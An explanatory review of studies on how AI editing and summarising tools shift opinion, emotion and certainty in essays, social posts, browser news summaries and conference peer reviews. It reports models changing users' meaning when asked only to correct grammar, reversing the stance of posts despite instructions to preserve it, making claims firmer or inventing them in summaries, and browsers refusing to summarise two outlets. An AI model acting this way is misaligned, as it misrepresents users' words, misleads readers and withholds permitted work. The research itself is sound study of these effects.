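The model may still have caused some of the neutrality. When one light user asked how money leads to happiness, the model began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". Anyone who pasted in that answer would have handed in a fairly neutral essay, whatever they believed. This user, however, took only the arguments from the answer and wrote that money "can certainly lead to happiness".

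Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, so a product team that tracked only satisfaction would not have noticed a problem.

### Editing essays from 2021

In the second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models the texts, so users' choices could not affect the result. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

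To estimate changes in meaning, the researchers turned each draft into an embedding and measured how far revision moved it. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, to a region where none of the students' essays lay. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did.

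One student listed the arguments on both sides and concluded that "both sides make valid points" but the benefits were greater. In its revision, gpt-5-mini wrote that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks, and reduced the opponents' case to an admission that the technology is imperfect. This made a balanced paragraph more one-sided, the opposite of the result in the essay trial.

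Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, but their prompts make this less clear. The prompts combined the request "Revise this essay for grammar" with the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. On one embedding measure, gpt-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's moved them by 0.033 and 0.012. About two thirds of the shift therefore depended on the comments, which included advice about content that a grammar check should have ignored.

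The label "minimal" is also misleading. The request was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which most editors would take as permission to change nearly everything.

Some of the grammar edits were plainly wrong. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, without the "perhaps".

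### More emotional words in a less personal text

Abdulhai and colleagues measured emotion with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list that links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each kind of word by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models raised the frequency of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. The paper's introduction describes this as "roughly doubling" both, which overstates the increases.

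Part of the rise might come from cutting other words. The models removed 40% to 60% of pronouns, along with many words like "the" and "this". Suppose a 100-word paragraph contains 6 emotional words and an editor cuts 20 words that carry no emotion. It now has 6 emotional words in 80, or 7.5 per 100, a rise of 25% even though the editor added none. The models also used 57% to 90% more adjectives, so some of the increase is probably real.

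A list like this counts words associated with emotion, which may not reflect what the author feels. A formal sentence about fatal accidents can score as highly emotional, while "I was in the car when it happened" might score zero. The models tended to remove first-person wording and anecdotes, so people might well find the edited essays colder despite the higher score.

### Edits that push opinions to one side

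Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models shift opinions when they polish short posts. They used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families and 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models had two tasks, improving Twitter posts and turning a one-sentence argument into a post. The researchers asked for ordinary help, such as making a post "more engaging", and instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

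Five classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier compares the text's embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour and with the average of those against. If a and b are these two similarities and T is a constant that the researchers tune on sample texts, the score is

score = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

so a text equally close to both averages scores 0.5. The final score is a weighted average of the five, in which the more accurate classifiers count for more. It put 86.6% of the human-written tweets and 90.1% of the human-written arguments on the correct side.

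The bias of an edit is the score after the edit minus the score before it. All nine models showed a bias on most topics, usually in the same direction as one another. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the models favoured positions such as gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against atheism and the death penalty.

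Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded posts from their main analysis if they ended up on the opposite side of the issue, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. They counted these posts separately, and the table gives the rates for two of the models. The gun control and death penalty figures come from the task of turning arguments into posts.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
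|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the study that users can't download, reversed the stance of far fewer posts than Gemma. But on feminism it was still about 20 times as likely to turn an opponent's post into a supportive one as to do the opposite. On atheism it did not show Gemma's lean.

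Some reversals look like missed sarcasm. One person wrote that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote this as a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Other posts were unambiguous. Llama 3.1 8B received an argument that God is impossible because miracles are impossible, and its "improved" post said that calling miracles impossible limits God's power.

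### What the opinion score can miss

The score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text in the "in favour" group, which isn't quite the same as the strength of the author's opinion. One feminist post, which began "I guess wanting and trying to make this world a better place" and ended by saying that this "makes me ugly", scored 0.70. Llama's version, which began "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive", scored 0.97. The original author may be just as committed to feminism as Llama's version suggests. The most obvious change is from bitter irony to cheerful pride, so some of the measured shift in opinion may be tonal drift.

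A change in style alone could also shift the scores in one direction. If opponents of feminism in the dataset write more rudely than supporters, a polite rewrite of an opponent's post will look more supportive, even if the argument is unchanged. No human readers checked the scores of the edited posts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether the score responds to political opinions. They told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views before it edited the posts, and the biases moved in the expected directions. As the instructions became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The score therefore responds to opinion, though it may also respond to politeness.

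The researchers also asked each model for a statement on each topic and scored its opinion in the same way. These stated opinions were a poor predictor of the editing biases. The correlation between the two was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits tended to make the text less favourable.

Gemma 3 12B moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a left-wing lean alone doesn't explain either. Perhaps the model tends to make posts sound more appreciative of their subject, which would raise a politician's score even without a political lean.

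### One line in the instructions to Grok

A company that puts a model into a product can introduce a bias of its own. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok gives readers background on a post. They ran X's published prompt five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life. Grok returned three short claims each time, 1,170 in all, and GPT-5.4 labelled their stance.

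For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements of the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

The researchers removed the four guidelines in X's prompt one at a time. The third was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.) Including this guideline widened the gap in support by 20 percentage points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant.

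Another guideline, which asked only for relevant context and background, made neutral claims more common, while a request for scientific studies made them less common. The same model can therefore look neutral or partisan depending on a few words that users of the feature don't normally see.

The audit covered one topic, using posts from 2016. It measured balance, not accuracy. Even if every claim under the pro-life posts were true, readers could still get a lopsided picture because Grok offered fewer supporting facts under the pro-choice posts.

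### How small edits could add up

A shift of a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1 sounds harmless. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what might happen if an AI system edited posts across a whole social network. They started from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person's opinion is a mixture of what they thought at the start and what they read from others:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

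Here xᵢ(0) is person i's innate opinion and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i, and the influences on each person add up to 1. The new part is f, the AI edit, which changes person j's opinion before anyone else reads it. In the simplest version,

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The closer m is to 1, the lighter the edit.

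Suppose everyone has an innate opinion of 0.9 and a stubbornness of 0.2, and that m = 0.9 and ν = 0.5. An edit turns 0.9 into 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Everyone would stay at 0.9 without the AI, but with it they read posts at 0.86 in the first round and move to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.868.

People then write from this slightly weaker opinion, and the AI weakens their posts again. The next two rounds bring opinion to about 0.845 and 0.828. It stops moving when people's opinions reproduce themselves:

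x = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.05)

This gives x = 0.22 / 0.28, or about 0.786. The final drop of 0.114 is nearly three times the 0.04 caused by one edit.

When everyone is equally stubborn and the influence people exert is spread evenly, the shift in average opinion equals the effect of one edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86. If stubbornness rises to 0.5, the multiplier falls to about 0.91, so the network slightly dampens the edit. The network amplifies an edit only if people are fairly easy to influence.

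The value of ν determines whether the AI only draws opinions closer together or also shifts their average. In a population split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, one edit with ν = 0.5 and m = 0.9 gives 0.14 and 0.86. The two camps move closer together, but the average stays at 0.5. With ν = 0.8, the results are 0.17 and 0.89, and the average rises to 0.53. A study that measured only the average would find no bias in the first case, although the edit changed every post.

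Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on Gemma 3 12B's. When 60% of users relied on the AI, the long-run shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. This is the largest value across many settings, not a forecast.

The simulations assume that people who adopt the AI accept every edit, and that edited wording sways readers just as a friend's own words would. Real users may reject a post that doesn't sound like them, and readers may discount polished text. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026, but nobody has measured whether it changed opinion there. The model shows how a small bias could grow, but nobody knows whether this has happened on any platform.

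### Studies that find flatter emotions

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. This happened with every model and prompt they tried, including prompts that told the model to preserve the sentiment. Amazon product reviews changed in a similar way.

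In comments published by the technology news site DIGIT, Eshghi said that negative sentiment moved further towards neutral than positive sentiment did. The average therefore rose even though positive tweets became less positive. For example, if one tweet's score goes from −0.8 to −0.3 and another's from 0.8 to 0.6, both tweets are milder, but their average rises from 0 to 0.15.

This flattening matters for researchers who use social media to track public feeling. When Wang and colleagues repeated earlier studies of climate opinion with rephrased tweets, they got noticeably different results. They could estimate the original sentiment from the rephrased text with a separate statistical model. They also had some success fine-tuning a language model to preserve emotion, which suggests that developers can reduce the flattening.

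Xu, Zhu and colleagues found something similar when four models, including Claude and Llama 3.3, continued or replied to climate posts from Twitter and Reddit. The models weakened negative emotions and often moved towards a neutral or even positive tone. Replying differs from editing, though, because a calm reply to an angry stranger may be appropriate, whereas rewriting an angry person's own post in a calm tone changes what that person said.

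*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models on Social Media* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of that work, reports that neutral wording became more common, but in most cases so did anger and fear. All three can increase if other emotions become rarer. The two accounts still disagree about negative emotion, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

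### The same essays with a different result

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, studied what models do when asked to improve an argument. Their material included the self-driving car essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used, other student essays, and some very short arguments in English and German. They measured 57 text features, including polarity, a sentiment score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

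Polarity fell on the English texts for all the models in the analysis. For the version of Llama 3.1 examined most closely, average polarity across all the texts fell from 0.132 to 0.114. It fell by more than 20% in 335 cases, rose by more than 20% in 211 and changed less in the other 203. Polarity rose strongly only in the German texts.

Percentage changes in such scores can mislead when the starting score is close to zero. A text that moves from 0.001 to 0.1 has risen by 9,900%, although both scores are close to neutral. The median is much more informative than the mean here, because a few such texts can dominate an average. For Llama, the mean change was +629% and the median was −15%.

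Huber and Niklaus conclude that the model makes texts more neutral, but their figures show only that it made mildly positive texts slightly less positive on average. This could happen because extreme texts became milder, or because every text became a little more negative, including those that were already negative. The climate study has better evidence of flattening because it found movement towards the middle from both ends of the scale.

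The rewrites were often better in other respects, as a flatter argument can still be clearer. Two reviewers compared originals and rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time on average, though they agreed with each other on only about two thirds of the texts.

### How text can become both more neutral and more emotional

"Neutral" meant taking no side in the essay trial and having a sentiment score near zero in the tweet study. An essay could be neutral in opinion but full of emotional words if, for example, it described the misery of debt and the joy of a secure home without taking a position on whether money brings happiness.

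Studies can also reach different conclusions depending on whether they count emotional words or take a net score, the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones. Suppose a paragraph has 6 positive and 3 negative words, and an edit of the same length has 9 and 6. The count of emotional words rises from 9 to 15, but the net score stays at 3.

This doesn't fully explain why the two studies of the self-driving car essays disagree. The essays were mildly positive to begin with, and in Abdulhai's experiment positive words increased by a larger percentage than negative ones, so the net score should have gone up. Huber and Niklaus found that it went down. They used different models, longer prompts (some with worked examples), and a sentiment classifier instead of a word list, any of which could explain the disagreement.

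How emotional the original text is also matters. Tweets about climate change are often heated, while a student essay on transport policy usually isn't. If a model pulls every text towards its own usual level of emotion, the edit formula from the network model could describe emotion too. Suppose the model's usual level is 8 emotional words per 100 and m = 0.5. A tweet with 16 per 100 would drop to 12, and an essay with 4 would rise to 6. A study of tweets would then report flattening and a study of essays would report amplification, although the model edited both in the same way. To test this, researchers would need to run the same models and prompts on both kinds of text.

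The request probably affects the result too. Asking a model to make a post more engaging encourages enthusiasm in a way that asking it to rephrase the post does not. An opinion piece already takes a side, which the model can strengthen, while an open question about money and happiness calls for a balanced answer.

Summarising many people's opinions also involves choosing whose feelings to represent, and Tsirtsis and colleagues cite Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) for evidence that models can be biased when they do this. Suppose five hotel guests are delighted and five are furious. "Guests had mixed experiences" matches the average sentiment of the ten reviews, but none of the guests had a mixed experience. "Most guests enjoyed their stay" keeps some of the warmth but gets the proportions wrong. The first summary would score higher on a measure based on average sentiment, even though a manager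 couldn't tell from it that half the guests were furious.

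## Audits of summaries and reviews in real use

The experiments so far mostly used prompts that researchers wrote. Many people use language models inside products, where a company has chosen the model and its instructions and the user only presses a button. An audit of news summaries in web browsers tested such products. An analysis of peer reviews at an AI conference examined text that professionals submitted as their own work.

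### News summaries in three browsers

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (July 2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues audited the summary features of Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, including MSNBC, Reuters and Fox News. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser, then requested and saved the default summary. After the researchers removed very short articles and video pages, 13,777 articles had a valid summary from all three browsers, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

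They had to leave out two sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently refused to summarise them. The results may not hold for outlets like these.

GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary for anger and fear (none, moderate or strong), for ideological lean on a five-point scale, and for stance towards each of the two main US parties. A smaller classifier, trained on more than 6 million news posts from Facebook, labelled each text as negative or not. The researchers compared these labels with one person's labels for 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The labels matched for 85% of the texts on negativity, 80% on anger, 74% on fear, 92% on stance towards Democrats, 82% on stance towards Republicans and 80% on ideological lean. Two people agreed on fear only 83% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that fear is hard to judge.

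To measure accuracy, GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and checked each one against the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% could not be verified from it. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 test sentences.

The unverifiable sentences were often harmless. In a manually checked sample, about a quarter contained correct background facts or information from elsewhere on the page. In other errors, the summary made a claim stronger than the article had. One article reported that Trump had made "few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley, a rival for the Republican nomination, and the summary said he had made none. Another article attributed an estimate of 200 immigration agents to one campaigner, and the summary attributed it to "rights advocates and local officials".

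Only 9 of the 880 sentences contained entirely made-up claims, but each was in a different summary, so 9 of the 90 summaries were affected. If the sample is typical, someone who reads ten summaries would encounter about one such sentence.

### Less anger, but sometimes more fear

In the tone results, "reduced" is the share of articles with the emotion whose summaries had less of it, and "introduced" is the share of articles without the emotion whose summaries had some.

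| | Reduced | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The two columns can't be subtracted from each other because the groups differ in size. About 10,700 articles expressed some fear and about 3,100 expressed none. In an average browser, fear fell in roughly 2,270 summaries and newly appeared in about 360. The second figure excludes summaries that turned moderate fear into strong fear.

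Random labelling errors could cause some changes in both directions, but they can't easily explain the fall in anger. GPT-5.2 labelled 59.5% of the articles as containing some anger, compared with 40.6% of Comet's summaries, 33.3% of Chrome's and 20.2% of Edge's. The evidence on fear is weaker, especially for Comet, where the share of texts with any fear fell only from 77.6% to 72.4%.

Shortening the articles may explain part of the change. A summary has less room for angry quotations, and the labelling prompt did not distinguish a reporter's anger from that of the people quoted. Xia and colleagues had no human-written summaries of the same articles, so it isn't clear whether the browsers removed more anger than a human editor would have.

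The browsers differed considerably:

| | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported by the article | 88.3% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| Anger reduced | 73% | 53% | 42% |
| Negativity reduced | 36% | 37% | 31% |
| Fear reduced | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| Fear introduced | 6% | 15% | 14% |
| Pro-Republican stance made more neutral | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Anti-Republican stance made more neutral | 24% | 24% | 20% |

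Edge removed the most anger but also had the highest average accuracy, so a good accuracy score doesn't show that a summary has kept the tone of its source. Despite its higher average, Edge produced fewer summaries in which every sentence was supported, 25.3% compared with 42.1% for Comet.

### Uneven treatment of the two parties

Averaged over the browsers, 41.2% of pro-Republican articles received a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The rates were almost equal for Democrats, at 34.9% for pro-Democratic articles and 33.3% for anti-Democratic ones.

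Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to explain the gap, and attributed at least part of it to the articles. Praise often depends on framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tends to be the substance of the article. Anti-Republican articles were usually entirely about Republican failings. Criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans, so it was easier to drop. In the full dataset, 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

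This explanation is plausible, though it rests on five articles of each kind. It also can't explain the differences between browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge neutralised pro-Republican articles far more often than Comet did (53% against 31%), but anti-Republican articles only slightly more often (24% against 20%).

Edge usually introduced its summaries with the phrase "clear, concise summary". The word "neutral" replaced "concise" in 3.5% of cases overall, but the rate was 6.6% for summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% for summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

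They could not tell where such a bias comes from. The products are proprietary, and a company's instructions, the model's training, a safety policy or the design of the feature could each produce the same pattern. An outside audit can compare a product's inputs and outputs, but to identify the cause, researchers would have to change one part at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with the published prompt for Grok.

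The outlet's reputation may matter too. Right-leaning articles received a more neutral summary 62% of the time when they appeared in a left-leaning outlet, compared with 42% in a centrist one. When summaries of neutral articles shifted, they tended to move towards the outlet's usual side. The models may be using the outlet's name to predict what an article argues, although the articles may also differ in ways the labels miss. If the models do use the name, people reading summaries of a partisan outlet's articles would see weaker versions of those that dissent from its usual views.

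### A calmer tone with firmer claims

To find out why some summaries were more alarming than the articles, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but had fearful summaries in all three browsers. They also read 159 neutral articles whose summaries were all negative. The fearful summaries most often added fear by stating a criticism or threat more directly, with weaker hedging. The negative summaries similarly kept the criticism but dropped most of the context that softened it.

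One MSNBC article had 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans cheques from the savings of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, including calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with short, explicit claims, for example that the cheques were "almost certainly not going to happen". In another case, only the order changed. The article first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it started, while the summaries began with the outbreak.

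The same summary could also be both calmer and more certain than its source. In an invented example, an article contains the sentence "Furious residents say the plant may have poisoned the river," and the summary has "Residents say the plant poisoned the river." The audit would count the removal of "furious" as an improvement, but the summary also leaves out "may".

Nobody knows how often this happens in the browsers. Xia and colleagues chose these articles because their summaries had become more fearful or negative, and they did not measure expressed certainty in the full set. The instructions for checking accuracy covered whether the article supported each fact but did not mention hedges. Researchers could measure the frequency by running a certainty judge, like the one Belem and colleagues built, on the same 41,331 summaries.

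### Is calmer news a distortion or a service?

Xia and colleagues mostly regard the changes as good for readers, though they also give arguments against this view. Earlier research links partisan news to polarisation and hostility towards the other party. Negative reporting lowers people's well-being and drives some away from news altogether. The summaries were also easier to follow than the articles. Of the articles that the researchers' classifier rated as unclear, 80.3% received a clear summary. Someone who has stopped reading the news because it is exhausting might be better informed if they read calm summaries.

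The argument against removing an article's tone is that tone carries information. Readers can judge how urgent or important an event is from a journalist's emphasis and emotion, and openly partisan language lets them see where the writer stands. Removing that language can hide a bias without correcting it, because the summary still relies on the facts that a partisan writer selected. The summaries were also less engaging than the originals for 78.0% of highly engaging articles.

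The audit's charts present less fear as better, but that depends on the event. A report on an approaching wildfire ought to worry people in its path. Any reduction in fear makes the text less faithful to its source, but it makes the text fit the evidence less well only if the original alarm was justified, which the audit did not check.

Toning down is easiest to justify in a news report whose angry adjectives add nothing to the facts. It is much harder to justify in an opinion piece, where the author mainly wants to convey a stance. A summary can report that stance without endorsing it. Comet's summary described one article as arguing that it was misleading to blame Trump for a problem. Edge's summary said that the same article "discusses whether Trump is responsible", and only then gave a milder version of its argument. Comet's wording is no more partisan, and it makes the author's view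 clearer. A summary like Edge's distorts the article even for readers who want calm news.

Xia and colleagues measured only texts, so their results don't show whether calmer summaries change readers' moods, opinions or trust. Readers might become less hostile to the other party, or they might underestimate how serious an event is. An experiment could test this by randomly giving some people the articles and others the summaries.

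### AI-written peer reviews at ICLR 2026

The team that ran the essay trial on money and happiness also studied peer reviews for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. These reviews express a professional judgement and can affect whether a paper is accepted.

The team took its labels from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. The software sorted reviews into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, and rated 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The team then selected about 9,000 papers with one fully human and one fully AI-generated review, so that both groups covered the same papers.

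According to the team's abstract, scores in the AI-written reviews were "a full point higher" on average, but the paper's figures are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human reviews, a gap of 0.3. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives almost the same averages, 4.4 and 4.1, from Pangram's own analysis. Reviewers could choose only even scores from 0 to 10, so a gap of 0.3 would result if 15 in every 100 reviewers had picked the next score up.

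Reviews from earlier conferences suggest a gap of about the same size. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Reviews written with a model's help gave higher scores than other reviews, by 0.24 points for human-written papers and 0.34 points for papers written with a model's help. Among accepted papers the gaps were −0.03 and 0.09, so most of the difference came from papers that were not accepted.

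The reviews also differed in emphasis. GPT-4o identified up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review, using a fixed list of categories. The table gives the team's figures, converted to approximate shares of reviews.

| Point raised | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
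| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Limited generalisation, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Overclaiming, as a weakness | 3.3% | 2.9% |

AI-written reviews mentioned clarity less often than human reviews did, both as praise and as criticism, perhaps because dense prose is less of an obstacle for a model than for a person. Although AI reviewers favored qualifications in the revision experiments, the AI-written reviews here complained about overclaiming almost as often as human reviews did, rather than more often.

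A review with a different emphasis isn't necessarily worse. AAAI officially supplied AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, based on 5,834 responses. But AAAI's system worked in several stages and used coding and search tools, whereas an ICLR reviewer short of time may have pasted a paper into a chatbot.

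### Detection errors and the choice to use AI

Pangram tested its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the detector labelled none of them as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence against frequent false alarms, although the company was judging its own product. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked the detector's labels against 58 reviews that authors had complained were AI-written. The detector had marked 86% of them as fully AI-generated. The people who complained may have relied on the same signs as the detector, so their complaints don't prove that the reviews were AI-written.

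If the detector made errors at random, each group would contain some reviews from the other, and the real differences would be larger than the measured ones. Errors that depend on style are a bigger problem. A detector finds typical AI prose most easily, so it may miss reviews from people who told a model to be blunt and brief. The "AI" group would then look more uniform, and perhaps kinder, than AI-written reviews are as a whole.

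The detector also classifies a review by its wording, which doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the score. A reviewer might read the paper, decide on a score of 4, and ask a model to turn notes into paragraphs. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, though according to Emi, having a model write the whole review could break the conference's code of ethics.

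Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers letting the model judge papers for them. But models reviewing on their own give much higher scores than these reviews did. When Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 ICLR papers, GPT averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for people. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three models averaged between 6.8 and 7.9. If reviewers had copied scores like these, the gap would be two or three points, not 0.3. Many probably chose the score themselves, or used prompts that made the model score more harshly.

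Pairing reviews by paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. ICLR asked reviewers to assess five papers in two weeks, according to Plagiarism Today. Reviewers who were rushed or knew less about the topic may have been more likely both to use a model and to give a lenient score. In that case, the gap would partly reflect which reviewers used AI. The data also don't include what each reviewer would have written unaided, so they can't show that a model changed anyone's opinion.

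The same problem affects another result from Baumann and colleagues. Among 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time on human scores and 71% on AI scores (counting ties as half). However, the decision-makers could read the reviews and may have discounted any that looked AI-written.

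Random assignment would separate the effect of the tool from the choice to use it. According to Baumann and colleagues, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, is randomly assigning reviewers in 2026 to work without a model, with open-ended help or with structured help, and the senior reviewers who rate the reviews don't know which group each review came from. This blinding matters because looking AI-written can lower a review's rating. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomised experiment at the ICML conference, the rating scale gave the lowest mark, 0, to any review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated".

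## How readers respond to hedges and to confident wording

Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" does harm mainly if someone believes the stronger claim or acts on it. Most of the studies so far compared texts with other texts. In the experiments below, researchers showed people answers that differed in how certain they sounded, then recorded whether the participants relied on the answers, checked them or changed their minds.

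### A game about capital cities

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 Americans whether they would rely on an imaginary AI agent called Marvin for hard questions about capital cities. Each person saw 106 questions, each with the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer, so they had little besides the wording to judge by. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later.

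Participants relied on replies with a booster 89.4% of the time, on plain replies 86.3% of the time, and on hedged replies 9.5% of the time. Readers evidently treat a plain sentence as a confident one, since adding a booster raised reliance by only 3.1 percentage points, compared with 76.8 for removing a hedge.

The 9.5% mostly reflects very strong hedges, since many of the hedged openings combined an admission of doubt with "maybe". Milder phrases got a more mixed response.

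| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| It is possible it's | 20% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| Undoubtedly it's | 84% |
| I know it's | 100% |

The hedges that models tend to drop from scientific prose, such as "may" and "suggests", are probably closer to the middle of this table than the top. If so, dropping one would have a smaller effect than the averages imply.

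The phrases came from 2023 chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which had answered multiple-choice questions and were often instructed to state their certainty. Only 53% of the answers with boosters and 32% of those with hedges were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so relying on nearly nine in ten boosted answers would have been a serious mistake. Today's models are far more accurate, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about readers than about chatbots.

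### Five early mistakes

Zhou and colleagues then had three new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds each, this time with full answers and feedback. Relying on a correct answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking the answer up scored 0. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with 0 points.

One group always saw accurate wording, with boosters on correct answers and hedges on wrong ones, and made the right choice 97% of the time. In the first 20 rounds, a second group saw five wrong answers with boosters, and a third saw five correct answers with hedges. The wording was accurate for everyone in the last 30 rounds.

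| Group | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five overconfident answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five underconfident answers | 66% | 98% |

Players who were given overconfident answers relied on 73% of them, and they still made more mistakes than the other groups after Marvin's wording became accurate. They also relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the comparison group. Being misled by boosters seems to have made them less sure what the hedges meant too.

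Underconfidence did more harm than overconfidence at first, but players soon forgave it. Over all 50 rounds, the two groups made the right choice about 82% and 85% of the time, a difference of fewer than two rounds. The lasting harm from overconfidence would matter more in a longer game if those players never recovered.

The scoring also affects what counts as a mistake. Gains and losses were equal, so relying on an answer raised the expected score whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong. Two thirds of the confident answers in the worst rounds were right, so distrusting them was a mistake in the game. Outside the game, one wrong answer about a drug dose could outweigh many right ones, so a reader who stays wary after being misled may be behaving sensibly.

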